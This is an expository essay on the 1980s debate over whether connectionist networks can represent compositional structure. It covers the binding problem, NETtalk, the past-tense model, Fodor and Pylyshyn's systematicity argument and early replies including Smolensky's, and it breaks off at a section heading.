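# Can Neural Networks Represent Compositional Structure? Fodor and Pylyshyn's Challenge and Smolensky's Tensor Products

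## How symbol systems and neural networks represented structure before 1988

Cognitive science has two rival accounts of thinking. Classicists hold that the mind works in some respects like a digital computer. In their view, it contains structured expressions built from symbols and thinks by transforming them according to rules. Connectionists model the mind as a network of many simple units joined by weighted connections, in which activity spreads from unit to unit and no component stores a rule.

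The two camps disagree most sharply about structure. The meaning of the sentence "John loves Mary" depends on its meaningful parts, or constituents, and on how they combine, a property called compositionality. "Mary loves John" has the same parts but a different meaning. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks cannot explain why thought is systematic, that is, why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied with the tensor product representation, a mathematical method for writing structured expressions as patterns of activity. Their dispute assumes much that both traditions had already worked out.

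### Symbols, and rules that apply by form

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, stated the classical picture compactly in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system, whose symbols are physical patterns that can occur as components of larger expressions. An expression consists of symbols in some physical relation, such as one next to another. The system also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object.

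Newell and Simon then hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If they were right, anything generally intelligent, including people, would turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and any such system that was large enough could be organised to be intelligent. They meant this as an empirical claim, like the doctrine that living things consist of cells, and they allowed that it might be false.

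The English past tense gives a small example of a symbolic rule. In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince wrote the regular rule as Past(x) = x + "ed", where x is a variable that can stand for any verb stem. The rule applies to a stem because of its form, meaning its grammatical category, regardless of what the verb means or how often anyone has used it. It therefore covers both "walk" and "rick", a verb invented in the 1950s that children readily turned into "ricked". A specific entry, Past(go) = "went", blocks the general rule for that one verb, and pronunciation rules determine whether the ending sounds like the one in "walked", "jogged" or "sweated".

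Fodor's 1975 book *The Language of Thought* applied this picture to mental life in general. According to the language of thought hypothesis, people think in an inner system of representations with a sentence-like structure. In their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn described this as a commitment to mental states with a combinatorial syntax and semantics. Complex representations contain simpler ones as parts, and the meaning of the whole follows from the parts and their arrangement. They thought the computing that matters for cognition consists of operations on symbols, but they did not think the brain resembles a commercial computer in its details.

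### Units, weights and activity vectors

Each unit in a network has a level of activity, which is a number. In a common version, unit *i* adds up the activities *s* of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the weight *w* of its connection, and passes the total through an S-shaped function:

E_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j,  s_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−E_i))

A unit's activation is close to 0 when its total input is strongly negative and close to 1 when its total input is large and positive. Positive weights excite the unit and negative weights inhibit it.

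If the units have a fixed order, a pattern of activity over them is a list of numbers, or vector. Four units with activities 1, 0, 1 and 0 are in the state (1, 0, 1, 0), which is a point in a four-dimensional space. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) defined a connectionist representation of a set of structures as a mapping from those structures to vectors. The representation is faithful if no two structures share a vector and no structure maps to the vector of all zeros. Simple codes for sentences do not meet even this modest requirement.

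Neural networks learn by changing their weights. In the oldest procedure, a "teacher" supplies the correct output for each training example. If an output unit is off but should be on, the procedure slightly raises the weights from all the active input units; if the unit is on but should be off, it slightly lowers them. This works only for networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) pointed out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that such networks have no internal representation and must rely on the coding they receive from outside. Their method, back-propagation, trains networks with "hidden" units between input and output, which lets the networks develop codes that nobody designed. It computes the error at the output and passes it backwards, layer by layer, to find how far and in which direction to shift each weight.

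Back-propagation appeared in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), in which the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their research group set out the connectionist programme. One volume covered foundations and the other covered psychological and biological models. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton began the opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by asking what makes people smarter than machines. People are neither quicker nor more precise, but they are far better at perceiving objects in natural scenes, understanding language and recalling the right memory for the context. The three researchers looked for the explanation in the style of computation.

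Fodor and Pylyshyn, who did not share the enthusiasm for connectionism, wrote of conferences and new books "nearly every day" and of talk of a scientific revolution. They described its supporters as an unlikely group that included philosophers who distrusted everyday notions such as belief, computer scientists who thought serial machines too weak, and researchers who wanted psychology to start from the brain. But they conceded that a uniform network of simple elements could compute a surprising amount.

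### Local and distributed representation

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted two ways a network can represent an item. A local representation uses one unit for each item. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items.

Their main argument for distributed codes was that such codes generalise without an added process. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the weights on the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". If the pattern for "gorilla" shares many of those units, the network's estimate that gorillas like onions also rises, as a person's would. If the network then learns that gibbons and orang-utans dislike onions, further weight changes confine the fact to the units that distinguish chimpanzees from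 other apes. With one unit per animal, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections doesn't affect the gorilla unit's, so the modeller has to add a separate process for generalising.

The drawback of sharing units is that a network cannot easily hold two patterns at once, such as those for "chimpanzee" and "onion."

### The binding problem

The obvious way to put two patterns on the same units is to add them, which is called superposition. Take four units and let the pattern for John be (1, 0, 1, 0), for Mary (0, 1, 1, 0) and for "loves" (0, 0, 0, 1). Adding the three patterns gives (1, 1, 2, 1) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". The two sentences would have the same sum whatever numbers we chose, because addition ignores order. The sum preserves who and what are involved but not who loves whom, so the code is not faithful.

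This is a case of the binding problem, which is the problem of representing which items go with which positions, or which properties with which objects. Hinton and colleagues illustrated it with dots on a plane, where one group of units codes a dot's horizontal position and another group codes its vertical position. The network can represent a single dot unambiguously, but two dots at (x1, y1) and (x2, y2) turn on two units in each group, and dots at (x1, y2) and (x2, y1) turn on the same units. A conventional computer avoids this by keeping each pair of coordinates in its own record, usually in neighbouring memory locations, but a network whose knowledge lies in its weights has no such records.

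One remedy is to give a unit to each combination of horizontal and vertical position. These conjunctive units solve the problem, but many are needed. With 100 units, the two-group code can divide each axis into 50 steps, whereas one unit per combination allows only a 10-by-10 grid. The number of units needed rises steeply with more dimensions.

Hinton and colleagues saw that the same difficulty affects any object with parts. The pattern for a whole cannot be the sum of the patterns for its parts. They proposed that a network should first combine each part with its role, making a new pattern for, say, John-as-lover, and then add up these new patterns. Smolensky later turned this idea into a general theory that covers most earlier network codes as special cases. In the mid-1980s, though, modellers mostly relied on two simpler devices.

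### A separate pool of units for each position

The most common method was to give each position in a structure its own group of units. In Hinton and colleagues' onion example, the pattern for chimpanzees is in an "agent" pool and the pattern for onions is in a "patient" pool. With the vectors above, "John loves Mary" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0) in the agent pool and (0, 1, 1, 0) in the patient pool. "Mary loves John" swaps the two patterns, so the two sentences now have different representations.

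*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. Sejnowski and Rosenberg moved a seven-letter window along the text and trained the network to produce the sound of the middle letter, using the other six as context. Each position in the window had its own pool of 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and exactly one unit in each pool was active at a time. These 203 input units fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units, with 18,629 adjustable weights in all.

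NETtalk uses both local and distributed codes. Its input code is local, with one unit for each letter at each position. Its output code is distributed, because 21 of the output units stand for features of articulation, such as voicing, and each feature belongs to many sounds.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained the network by back-propagation on 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech. After 50 passes it got 95% of the sounds right. It got 78% right on another 439 words from the same child without further training, so it had learned regularities as well as memorised examples. Small random changes to every weight barely affected its performance. Results like these, from a program with no pronunciation rules, partly explain the excitement over networks.

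However, the pools have serious limits as a way to represent structure. Smolensky described them as registers, or fixed storage slots. Their number is set in advance, so seven pools cannot hold an eighth letter. Sejnowski and Rosenberg acknowledged that the window cut off more distant information that affects pronunciation and stress. For instance, the pronunciation of "read" depends on its grammatical role, and the word that determines which pronunciation is correct may lie well outside the seven-letter window.

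Each pool also has its own units and weights, so what a network learns about the letter "a" in the third pool doesn't carry over to the letter "a" in the fifth. NETtalk avoided this problem because every letter of the text passed through every pool in turn. A network with separate pools for agents and patients, trained on John only as an agent, couldn't use what it had learned when John first appeared as a patient.

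The pools also cannot hold two structures at once. In Smolensky's example, superposing the strings *ab* and *cd* puts *a* and *c* in the first pool and *b* and *d* in the second, the same pattern that *ad* and *cb* produce. The binding problem therefore recurs at the level of whole strings, since the pattern does not show which letters belong together.

### Coding a sound with its neighbours

The other device drops positions and records each item together with its neighbors. The best-known example is Rumelhart and McClelland's model of how children learn the English past tense, described in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a chapter of the 1986 volumes. The model takes the sounds of a verb stem as input and produces the sounds of the past form.

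They started from the "Wickelphone", a sound together with the sounds immediately before and after it, named after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren. "Came" has three: *k* between the start of the word and the vowel, the vowel between *k* and *m*, and *m* between the vowel and the end. The triples overlap, so they imply the order of the sounds without stating it. But 35 distinct sounds give more than 42,000 possible triples, and a network with one input unit and one output unit for each triple would require about two billion connections.

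Describing each sound by a few phonetic features, such as whether it is a vowel, takes far fewer units. But a plain list of features brings back the binding problem. Rumelhart and McClelland noted that when a word contains more than one triple, the list doesn't show which features belong together. They therefore used conjunctive units, each standing for a feature of the central sound combined with a feature of each neighbour, and trimmed the set to 460. The model represents a word as the subset of these units that its triples activate.

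Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network with the older, direct learning rule on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 less common ones, most of them regular. Children often say "came" at first, then "comed", and eventually "came" again. The model's performance on common irregular verbs showed the same dip and recovery, and for about 20 rounds of training after the new verbs were added, it produced the wrong regular forms more strongly than the right ones. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that rules may describe behaviour without being written anywhere in the mechanism, much as a rule can describe the shape of a honeycomb. However, the dip began when they changed the mix of verbs, and they acknowledged that a child's vocabulary changes less abruptly than their training schedule did.

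The neighbour code can represent *ab* and *cd* together, because "*a* before *b*" and "*c* before *d*" cannot be mistaken for *ad* and *cb*. But it cannot distinguish some strings that repeat the same symbols. Smolensky pointed out that a string of three *a*'s and a string of four contain the same set of neighbour triples. Pinker and Prince found an example in Oykangand, an Australian language, where *albal* ("straight") and *albalbal* ("ramrod straight") receive identical codes. The code also misses similarities between words. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, although they sound alike and languages often change one such sequence into the other.

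Pinker and Prince traced much of this to the input. A word is an ordered string, but a network of this type receives an unordered set of active units. The model also had no representation of a word apart from its sound, so "ring" and "wring" produced the same input even though their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". Pinker and Prince concluded that the model could be repaired only by copying principles from the symbolic theories it was meant to replace. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the argument about verbs, but they judged that the model's core ideas had entered many areas of language research.

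## Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument against connectionism

The past-tense debate concerned one part of English, but Fodor and Pylyshyn made a much more general case in the journal *Cognition* in 1988. They argued that networks of the kind connectionists were building have the wrong architecture for thought, however well any single network performs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn began by setting aside questions that they thought had muddled the debate. Both sides accept that minds have states that represent the world, unlike the philosophers and behaviourists who want to do without such states. Both can also accept that neurons carry out everything the mind does. A classical machine needs explicit symbols to work on, but its rules can be wired in, so the dispute does not depend on whether the mind stores explicit rules, as connectionists often supposed it did. Such a machine can also perform many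 operations at once.

The remaining disagreement is about the cognitive level, which Fodor and Pylyshyn define as any level at which a system's states encode properties of the world. Connectionists say what the nodes of their networks stand for, whether a node is one unit or a group of units whose joint pattern has a meaning. Their models are therefore theories at the cognitive level and have to get the facts about thought right.

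### What makes a model classical

The only basic relation between nodes in a network is causal, in that activity in one raises or lowers activity in another. Expressions in a classical model also have causal relations, but they have structural relations as well, above all that of part to whole. Fodor and Pylyshyn based their definition of a classical model on this difference.

One half of the definition is the language of thought, in which the meaning of a complex representation follows from its parts. Those parts may themselves have parts, down to atomic representations, which have no meaningful parts.

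The other half is that processes must be sensitive to the structure of representations. A classical operation turns any representation of one form into a representation of another form. For example, one operation might turn anything of the form P&Q into P. It would turn A&B into A, and the far more complicated (A or B or C) & (D or E or F) into (A or B or C).

Fodor and Pylyshyn meant both halves literally, as claims about the brain. If one symbol is part of another, some physical relation between brain states must correspond to "part of". They described the correspondence as a mapping F from expressions to brain states, built up step by step:

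F[P&Q] = B(F[P], F[Q])

Here B is some physical relation between two brain states. To find the state for (A&B)&C, we apply the rule twice and get B(B(F[A], F[B]), F[C]). The same relation joins A to B and joins A&B to C. The parts need not lie side by side in the brain, since an ordinary computer also scatters neighbouring symbols across its memory. But these physical relations must cause the system's behaviour, so a system that stored structured expressions and then ignored their structure would not be classical.

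Classicists want both halves for a reason that comes from logic. "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" entails "Mary went to the store", and the second sentence is also a part of the first. A machine that only detaches the parts of conjunctions will therefore draw valid inferences without using what the sentences mean. Classicists hoped to extend this method from strict logic to everyday reasoning, and so to explain how a physical mechanism can think sensibly. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this a hope because nobody had yet worked it out for common-sense inference.

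### Two machines that infer A from A&B

They illustrated the difference with two simple machines. The classical one writes expressions such as "A", "B", "A&B" and "A&C&D" on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape, the machine writes P. The connectionist one is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" connects to nodes labelled "A" and "B". When the first node becomes active, it activates the other two.

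Both machines get from A&B to A. On the tape, the expression "A&B" contains the expression "A", and the machine's rule relies on this. In the network, the node labelled "A&B" is connected to the node labelled "A" but doesn't contain it, and someone had to add that connection.

The node labeled "A&B" has no parts, which is easy to miss because the label has parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that the labels don't affect how the network runs. If we relabel every node, activity spreads exactly as before, whereas changing the symbols on a classical machine's tape changes what the machine does. The lines in a network diagram can also mislead. In a linguist's tree diagram of a sentence, a line means that one phrase is part of another, but in a network it means only that one node sends activity to another.

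### Why spreading a code over many units does not give it parts

A connectionist might object that this network is oversimplified, since it uses one node for each proposition. A distributed representation is a pattern of activity over many nodes, so it has parts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a distributed representation has the wrong kind of parts. A representation has constituents only if its parts represent something. The word "Mary" is a constituent of "John loves Mary" because "Mary" has a meaning of its own. The units in a distributed pattern may have no meaning of their own, in which case the pattern is as atomic as a single unit. Constituency is a relation between representations, so it does not follow from distribution, which relates a representation to the hardware that implements it.

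Many connectionists held that a concept such as CUP is a pattern over units that stand for "microfeatures", such as "has a handle". Fodor and Pylyshyn denied that this makes "has a handle" a constituent of CUP. At most it is part of the definition of a cup, and a symbol need not contain the symbols that define it. "Is a bachelor" means the same as "is an unmarried man" but does not contain that phrase. A language could have a single unanalysed word for each.

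Hinton and colleagues' proposal to join each item to its role came closer to real structure. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's reading, the thought that John loves Mary then becomes a set of active features:

{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}

Each of these features is a primitive, like "has a handle". The name "John-agent" has two parts, but the feature itself does not.

If we treat the subsets of this set as its constituents, some of them match no phrase in the sentence. The subset {loves, Mary-patient} matches the phrase "loves Mary", but {John-agent, Mary-patient} matches none.

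A worse problem appears when someone believes two things at once, that John loves Mary and that Bill hates Sally. The set is now:

{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}

The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary gives exactly the same set. So do the beliefs that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally, and that John hates Sally and Bill loves Mary. "Mary-patient" does not specify whether Mary is loved or hated. The same problem arose when the separate pools of units had to represent two strings at once.

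We could make the features more informative by replacing "John-agent" with a feature for John as the agent of loving Mary. That separates the four beliefs but requires far more features. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, the original scheme needs 2,100 features: 1,000 for agents, 1,000 for patients and 100 for verbs. The richer scheme needs one for every combination of agent, verb and patient, or 100 million, and this covers only sentences with one clause. Since one thought can contain another, the number of primitives approaches the number of sentences in the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn cited an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many grammatical twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. The richer features still cannot distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary",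 since the two sentences share all their features.

The remaining repair is to give the features internal structure, so that "John-agent" actually consists of something for John and something for agent. Smolensky's tensor products later did this. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that anyone who did so had conceded the argument, because the parts of such a feature would be related in the same way as the parts of a classical symbol.

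### Productivity

So far the argument shows only that classical and connectionist models differ. To show that the mind has a classical architecture, Fodor and Pylyshyn cited four features of thought and language.

People can understand and think indefinitely many different things, yet their brains are finite. A finite system can do this if it has a limited stock of basic representations and rules for building ever larger ones out of smaller ones. Most of such a system's representations must therefore have parts. Linguists, above all Noam Chomsky, had long made this argument about language.

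Fodor and Pylyshyn held that knowing a language means being able, in principle, to understand unboundedly many sentences, even though nobody ever understands more than a finite number. They compared this with knowing how to add. Someone who can add knows a method that covers unboundedly many sums, although tiredness and limited memory stop them from doing very long ones. Extra time or a pencil and paper will often improve a person's performance, which suggests that the limit lies in memory and attention, not in what the person knows. Classical machines keep memory separate from the program. Lengthening the tape of a Turing machine (the mathematician Alan Turing's idealised computer) gives it more memory without changing its program. In a network, the units and connections are the memory, so adding more of them produces a different network.

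Rumelhart and McClelland had already declined to accept the premise that unlimited recursion, the repeated placing of one structure inside another of the same kind, is essential to human thought. They cited the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but almost impossible for people to follow. A standard computer parser handles it easily, so they concluded that people do not work like the parser.

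Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this sentence is hard because it nests one clause in the middle of another, which puts a heavy load on memory. Other recursive sentences are easy, and children can follow "The House That Jack Built", with its dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. McClelland and Alan Kawamoto had suggested that a parser could deal with such sentences by processing one phrase at a time with its immediate surroundings. But in "What did the girl promise your friends that she would read?" the word "what" belongs with "read", at the other end of the sentence, and the question is still clear. These examples show that people can handle some recursive structure, but not that the underlying capacity is unlimited. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that no argument could force anyone to idealise the capacity as unlimited, so they left the point open and turned to an argument that did not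 depend on it.

### Systematicity and the phrase book

Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is learned separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that native speakers are never in this position. Any native speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. This systematicity belongs to grammar and not to vocabulary, which people do learn item by item, so someone can know the word "cat" without knowing the term "deciduous conifer".

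If sentences have constituents, systematicity follows. Suppose English allows any sentence made of a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, then "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences, and anyone who has mastered the rule knows all four. With 50 noun phrases and 20 verbs, the same rule yields 50 × 20 × 50 = 50,000 sentences. The phrase book would need a separate entry for each, and a learner could learn any selection of them.

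The derivation requires "John" and "the girl" to belong to the same category. A grammar could instead have separate categories for subjects and objects, with "John" only in the first and "the girl" only in the second. Its speakers could then form "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn mentioned this issue in a footnote, citing Pinker's evidence that children never go through a stage of treating subject and object noun phrases as different kinds. But this is a finding about children, and the definition of a classical model doesn't guarantee a shared category.

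The argument then moves from language to thought. Understanding a sentence involves having the thought that it expresses. So if anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other. Thoughts involve mental representations, and something must explain why anyone who can form one of these representations can form the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the two representations have the same parts in different arrangements. The role features do not help here either, because in the network "John-agent" is no more related to "John-patient" than it is to "has a handle".

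Of the four arguments, the one from systematicity needs the weakest assumptions. The argument from productivity starts from an unlimited capacity, which no one can observe. The argument from systematicity starts from pairs of short, ordinary sentences where people who understand one also understand the other, so a connectionist who thinks the mind is entirely finite can still accept it. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's terms, productivity depends on nobody having a finite intellectual competence, while systematicity depends only on nobody having a "punctate" one, that is, a mind consisting of the ability to think, say, 74 unrelated thoughts.

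Fodor and Pylyshyn also expected animals to be systematic. Otherwise, we would often find animals that can represent one thing as standing in some relation to another but not the reverse. Such an animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger than the square. They allowed for special cases, such as the shape of a predator or the song of the animal's own species, to which an animal may respond as an unanalysed whole. They called the question empirical and were "prepared to bet" on the answer, but they cited no experiments. Their evidence for systematicity comes almost entirely from human language.

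### Compositionality and inference

The parts that sentences share must also keep roughly the same meaning in each. Someone who understands "John loves the girl" can understand "the girl loves John" only because the words contribute roughly the same meaning to both. This property is called compositionality, and idioms lack it. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help anyone discover that a man who kicked the bucket is dead, and the idiom has no systematic relation to "the man kicked over the bucket".

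Entailment supports the same conclusion. Anything that is a brown cow is brown and is a cow, and the pattern holds for red squares and many other combinations. This depends on "brown" meaning the same in "is a brown cow" as in "is brown".

Fodor and Pylyshyn said that nobody knew how compositional English was, and they did not claim that it was perfectly so. But they suspected that people overestimate the exceptions. For example, "good" may always mean roughly "answering to our interest in things of that kind", even though its meaning seems to change with the noun. The noun determines the interest, so a good book is good to read and a good rest leaves one refreshed.

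Smolensky had argued that the representation of coffee varies with its context, so its versions have only a family resemblance. In reply, Fodor and Pylyshyn considered the inference from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" to "turtles are slower than Ferraris." The conclusion follows because "slower than" names the same relation each time. If it named merely similar relations, we would need an account of similarity that guaranteed the conclusion. Requiring each relation to be transitive is not enough, because "furrier than" is also transitive. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, it does not follow that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

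The last of the four arguments concerns inference. Anyone who can infer P from P&Q&R can infer P from P&Q. A classical machine draws both inferences by the same operation, detaching one part of a conjunction. In the network, P&Q and P&Q&R are separate nodes, each with its own connections, and a network can contain either without the other. The architecture would therefore allow a mind that simplified conjunctions of one, three or five parts but not of two, four or six, or one that simplified only premises acquired on a particular day, although real people do not have such gaps.

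### A mechanism, not a stipulation

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought these arguments were much the same. A classical theory generates its representations by rules, so if it yields one representation, it also yields the others with the same structure. A connectionist theory, as they saw it, gives only a list, and a list can contain any collection of items. A network might happen to be systematic, but the theory should lead us to expect gaps.

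A connectionist who accepts that minds are systematic could easily make it a rule to give a network a node for "the girl loves John" whenever it has a node for "John loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn's central demand in the 1988 paper was that the theorist do more than stipulate that all minds are systematic. The theorist must also describe a mechanism that enforces the stipulation, and so explain how nature produces only systematic minds.

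Building a single network that handles both sentences would meet only a weaker standard, because it would not explain why human minds are never unsystematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of only one mechanism that would explain this, a classical architecture. They doubted that learning from the frequency of examples could supply another, and this became a separate research question in the 1990s.

### The implementation dilemma

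Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that networks could have structured representations. A network can imitate a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can manipulate any symbols. In their view, though, such a network only implements a symbolic system. It shows how a brain might run that system, but it doesn't change the psychological theory, which describes what the system computes with its symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to networks as theories of implementation, and they thought that many popular arguments for connectionism made sense only if networks were understood that way. One of these arguments is about speed. Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, but people recognise a word or a face in well under a second. That leaves time for only about 100 steps in a row, whereas conventional programs for such tasks take thousands or millions. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that absolute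 speed is a property of the hardware. The "hundred-step constraint" shows that the brain doesn't run symbolic programs in the way electronic computers do, but nobody had claimed that it did. The VAX, a widely used computer of the time, was a network of threshold elements with electrical activity almost everywhere at once, yet at the level of its programs it was still a symbol processor. Likewise, a symbolic machine can survive local damage if its memory spreads each symbol over a large area, as optical stores do.

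Fodor and Pylyshyn ended by describing four options for connectionists. Connectionists could keep unstructured representations despite the arguments from productivity and systematicity. They could accept structured representations but keep association as the only mental process. Fodor and Pylyshyn compared this to having the can but not the opener, because association cannot use the structure. Connectionists could also offer their networks as theories of implementation, though the movement would then lose many of its supporters. Or they could limit their claims to the parts of the mind that draw statistical inferences.

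McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, put the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain the systematicity of thought, it is not an adequate theory of cognitive architecture, but if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to one. A connectionist who accepts that thought is systematic therefore needs to explain systematicity without implementing a language of thought. Some critics avoided the dilemma by denying that thought is systematic.

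### Early replies

Rumelhart and McClelland had in effect accepted one side of the dilemma in 1986 and denied that it mattered. They agreed that simple threshold units could make up any computing machine, including one that matches a Turing machine in every respect except unlimited hardware. They didn't pursue the idea because they thought recursion was marginal to human thinking. That is a reasonable answer to the argument from productivity, but it doesn't help with "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", which involve no recursion.

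Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, went further. They agreed that connectionism is a theory of implementation and that psychology needs structured representations. They pointed out that connectionists had been trying to implement such representations for years, so structure could hardly be the point of dispute. But they rejected the inference that implementation is irrelevant to psychology. That conclusion follows only if the cognitive level is autonomous, meaning that we can specify and explain what happens there without mentioning the levels below it.

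A program is in one sense independent of the machine that runs it, but the machine still determines how long the program takes and how it fails. Chater and Oaksford illustrated this with an inefficient method of addition, which repeatedly subtracts 1 from the second number and adds 1 to the first until the second number is 0. The method always gives the right answer, but it takes a million steps to add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000, a sum most people do in less than a second. So the hundred-step constraint excludes some theories of how people add, and would even if the true limit were 1,000 or 10,000 steps.

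They similarly argued that spreading a symbol across physical space is not enough to explain the errors people make after brain damage. In a network with distributed codes, things with similar meanings have similar patterns, so a damaged pattern for one fruit's name tends to settle on something related, such as the name of another fruit. That would explain why some errors are close in meaning to the right word. If the distributed code had no connection with meaning, damage would destroy the symbol outright.

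Chater and Oaksford's most ambitious example concerned everyday reasoning. If I see Fred walk past my window at nine, I infer that he is going to buy his morning paper. The inference fails if it is Christmas Day, if someone is mugging Fred, or if he is already holding a newspaper, and the possible exceptions are endless. A classical theory that keeps to the cognitive level must include these exceptions in its rules. It cannot easily group them under a general heading such as "distracting situations", because a road accident might stop Fred from buying a paper but not from going to work. They suggested that a network with distributed codes gets such default conclusions from its implementation, just as the ape network extended a liking for onions from chimpanzees to gorillas until it learned otherwise. They called this a toy example and described such connectionist work as embryonic.

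Chater and Oaksford make a strong case that implementation is relevant to theories of cognition, and most of it holds even if their account of default reasoning is wrong. But it does not help settle whether the mind's architecture is connectionist or symbolic. They offered no connectionist explanation of systematicity, and someone could accept everything they wrote about speed and damage and still hold that the mind computes with structured symbols.

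Other critics attacked the argument itself. Antony (1991), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, described it as having two premises, that the mind's architecture is classical and that classical and connectionist architectures are incompatible. He judged the defence of the first to be an invalid inference to the best explanation and the defence of the second to be question-begging. Fodor and Pylyshyn did support the inference partly by remarking that no other explanation seemed available. Antony still thought they had set connectionists an important empirical challenge.

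In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, if valid, proves a false conclusion that they did not intend. It would rule out compositional structure in every network, including those that implement a symbol system, which everyone agrees are possible. He thought they had gone wrong by underestimating the difference between local and distributed codes. Their example used one unit per proposition, and they remarked that nothing would change if each node were a pattern over many units. They could reply that they had ruled out only networks that are connectionist at the cognitive level and also have structured representations at that level. But that reply assumes that any network with structure implements a classical system. Smolensky disputed this, holding that a distributed pattern could have structure of another kind.

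## Smolensky's first reply: constituents that change with context, 1987 to 1990

Smolensky accepted that thought is systematic and that a theory of the mind must explain why. He also agreed that mental states need constituents, but he denied that these have to be classical symbols. He was able to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn in 1987, in *The Constituent Structure of Connectionist Mental States*, because their paper had circulated as a manuscript before it appeared in print. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, counts him among the connectionists who took the challenge "very seriously". Horgan and Tienson, in *Connectionism and the Philosophy of Mind*, put his reply with the papers that asked whether networks can provide structured representations, and grouped those that asked whether cognition requires them separately.

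The reply rests on a general view of what networks describe, which Smolensky set out in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). The paper appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints comments by other researchers alongside its main articles. Many of the early objections came from those comments.

### Exact laws below the level of concepts

Smolensky began by distinguishing conscious rule-following from intuition. A beginner in physics who works through a memorised procedure is following rules made up of concepts the beginner is aware of, so symbolic programs model this well. Intuition covers perception, fluent speech and most practised skills. According to Smolensky, classicists assumed that intuition runs on the same kind of rules, applied unconsciously. He replaced this assumption with three claims.

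The state of the intuitive system at any moment is a vector of unit activities. This vector changes according to an equation whose connection weights are the system's knowledge. Concepts that people are conscious of, such as coffee, have distributed representations. A complete, formal and precise description of intuition is generally feasible only at the level of the units, which Smolensky called the subconceptual level. He called the activities of individual units subsymbols. Descriptions in terms of concepts are still possible, but they are generally incomplete, informal or approximate.

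Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the finer level changed little. Subsymbols also represent things, so in their view a subsymbolic theory posits the same kind of states as a symbolic one and merely "slice[s] them thinner". They found it extraordinary that Smolensky thought breaking representations into features was unique to networks, since classicists had long done this with speech sounds, visual scenes and word meanings. Alan Prince and Steven Pinker made the same point in their commentary, noting that linguists describe sounds by features such as voicing and that ordinary symbolic rules operate on those features. This shows that fine-grained features are compatible with a classical theory, but it does not address Smolensky's further claims that only numerical operations act on the features and that no exact rules hold at the level above.

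Smolensky compared the symbolic level to classical mechanics and the network level to quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics describes large objects very well, though only approximately, and quantum mechanics explains why it works where it does. A computer program, by contrast, describes the computer's behaviour exactly, so we can predict what the computer will do without considering its hardware. If symbolic programs described thought this exactly, networks would only implement them, which Smolensky said would be a "genuine defeat" for the research he had in mind. To escape the dilemma, he argued that networks have structure and that symbolic theories describe this structure only approximately.

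### A network that obeys Ohm's law when it can

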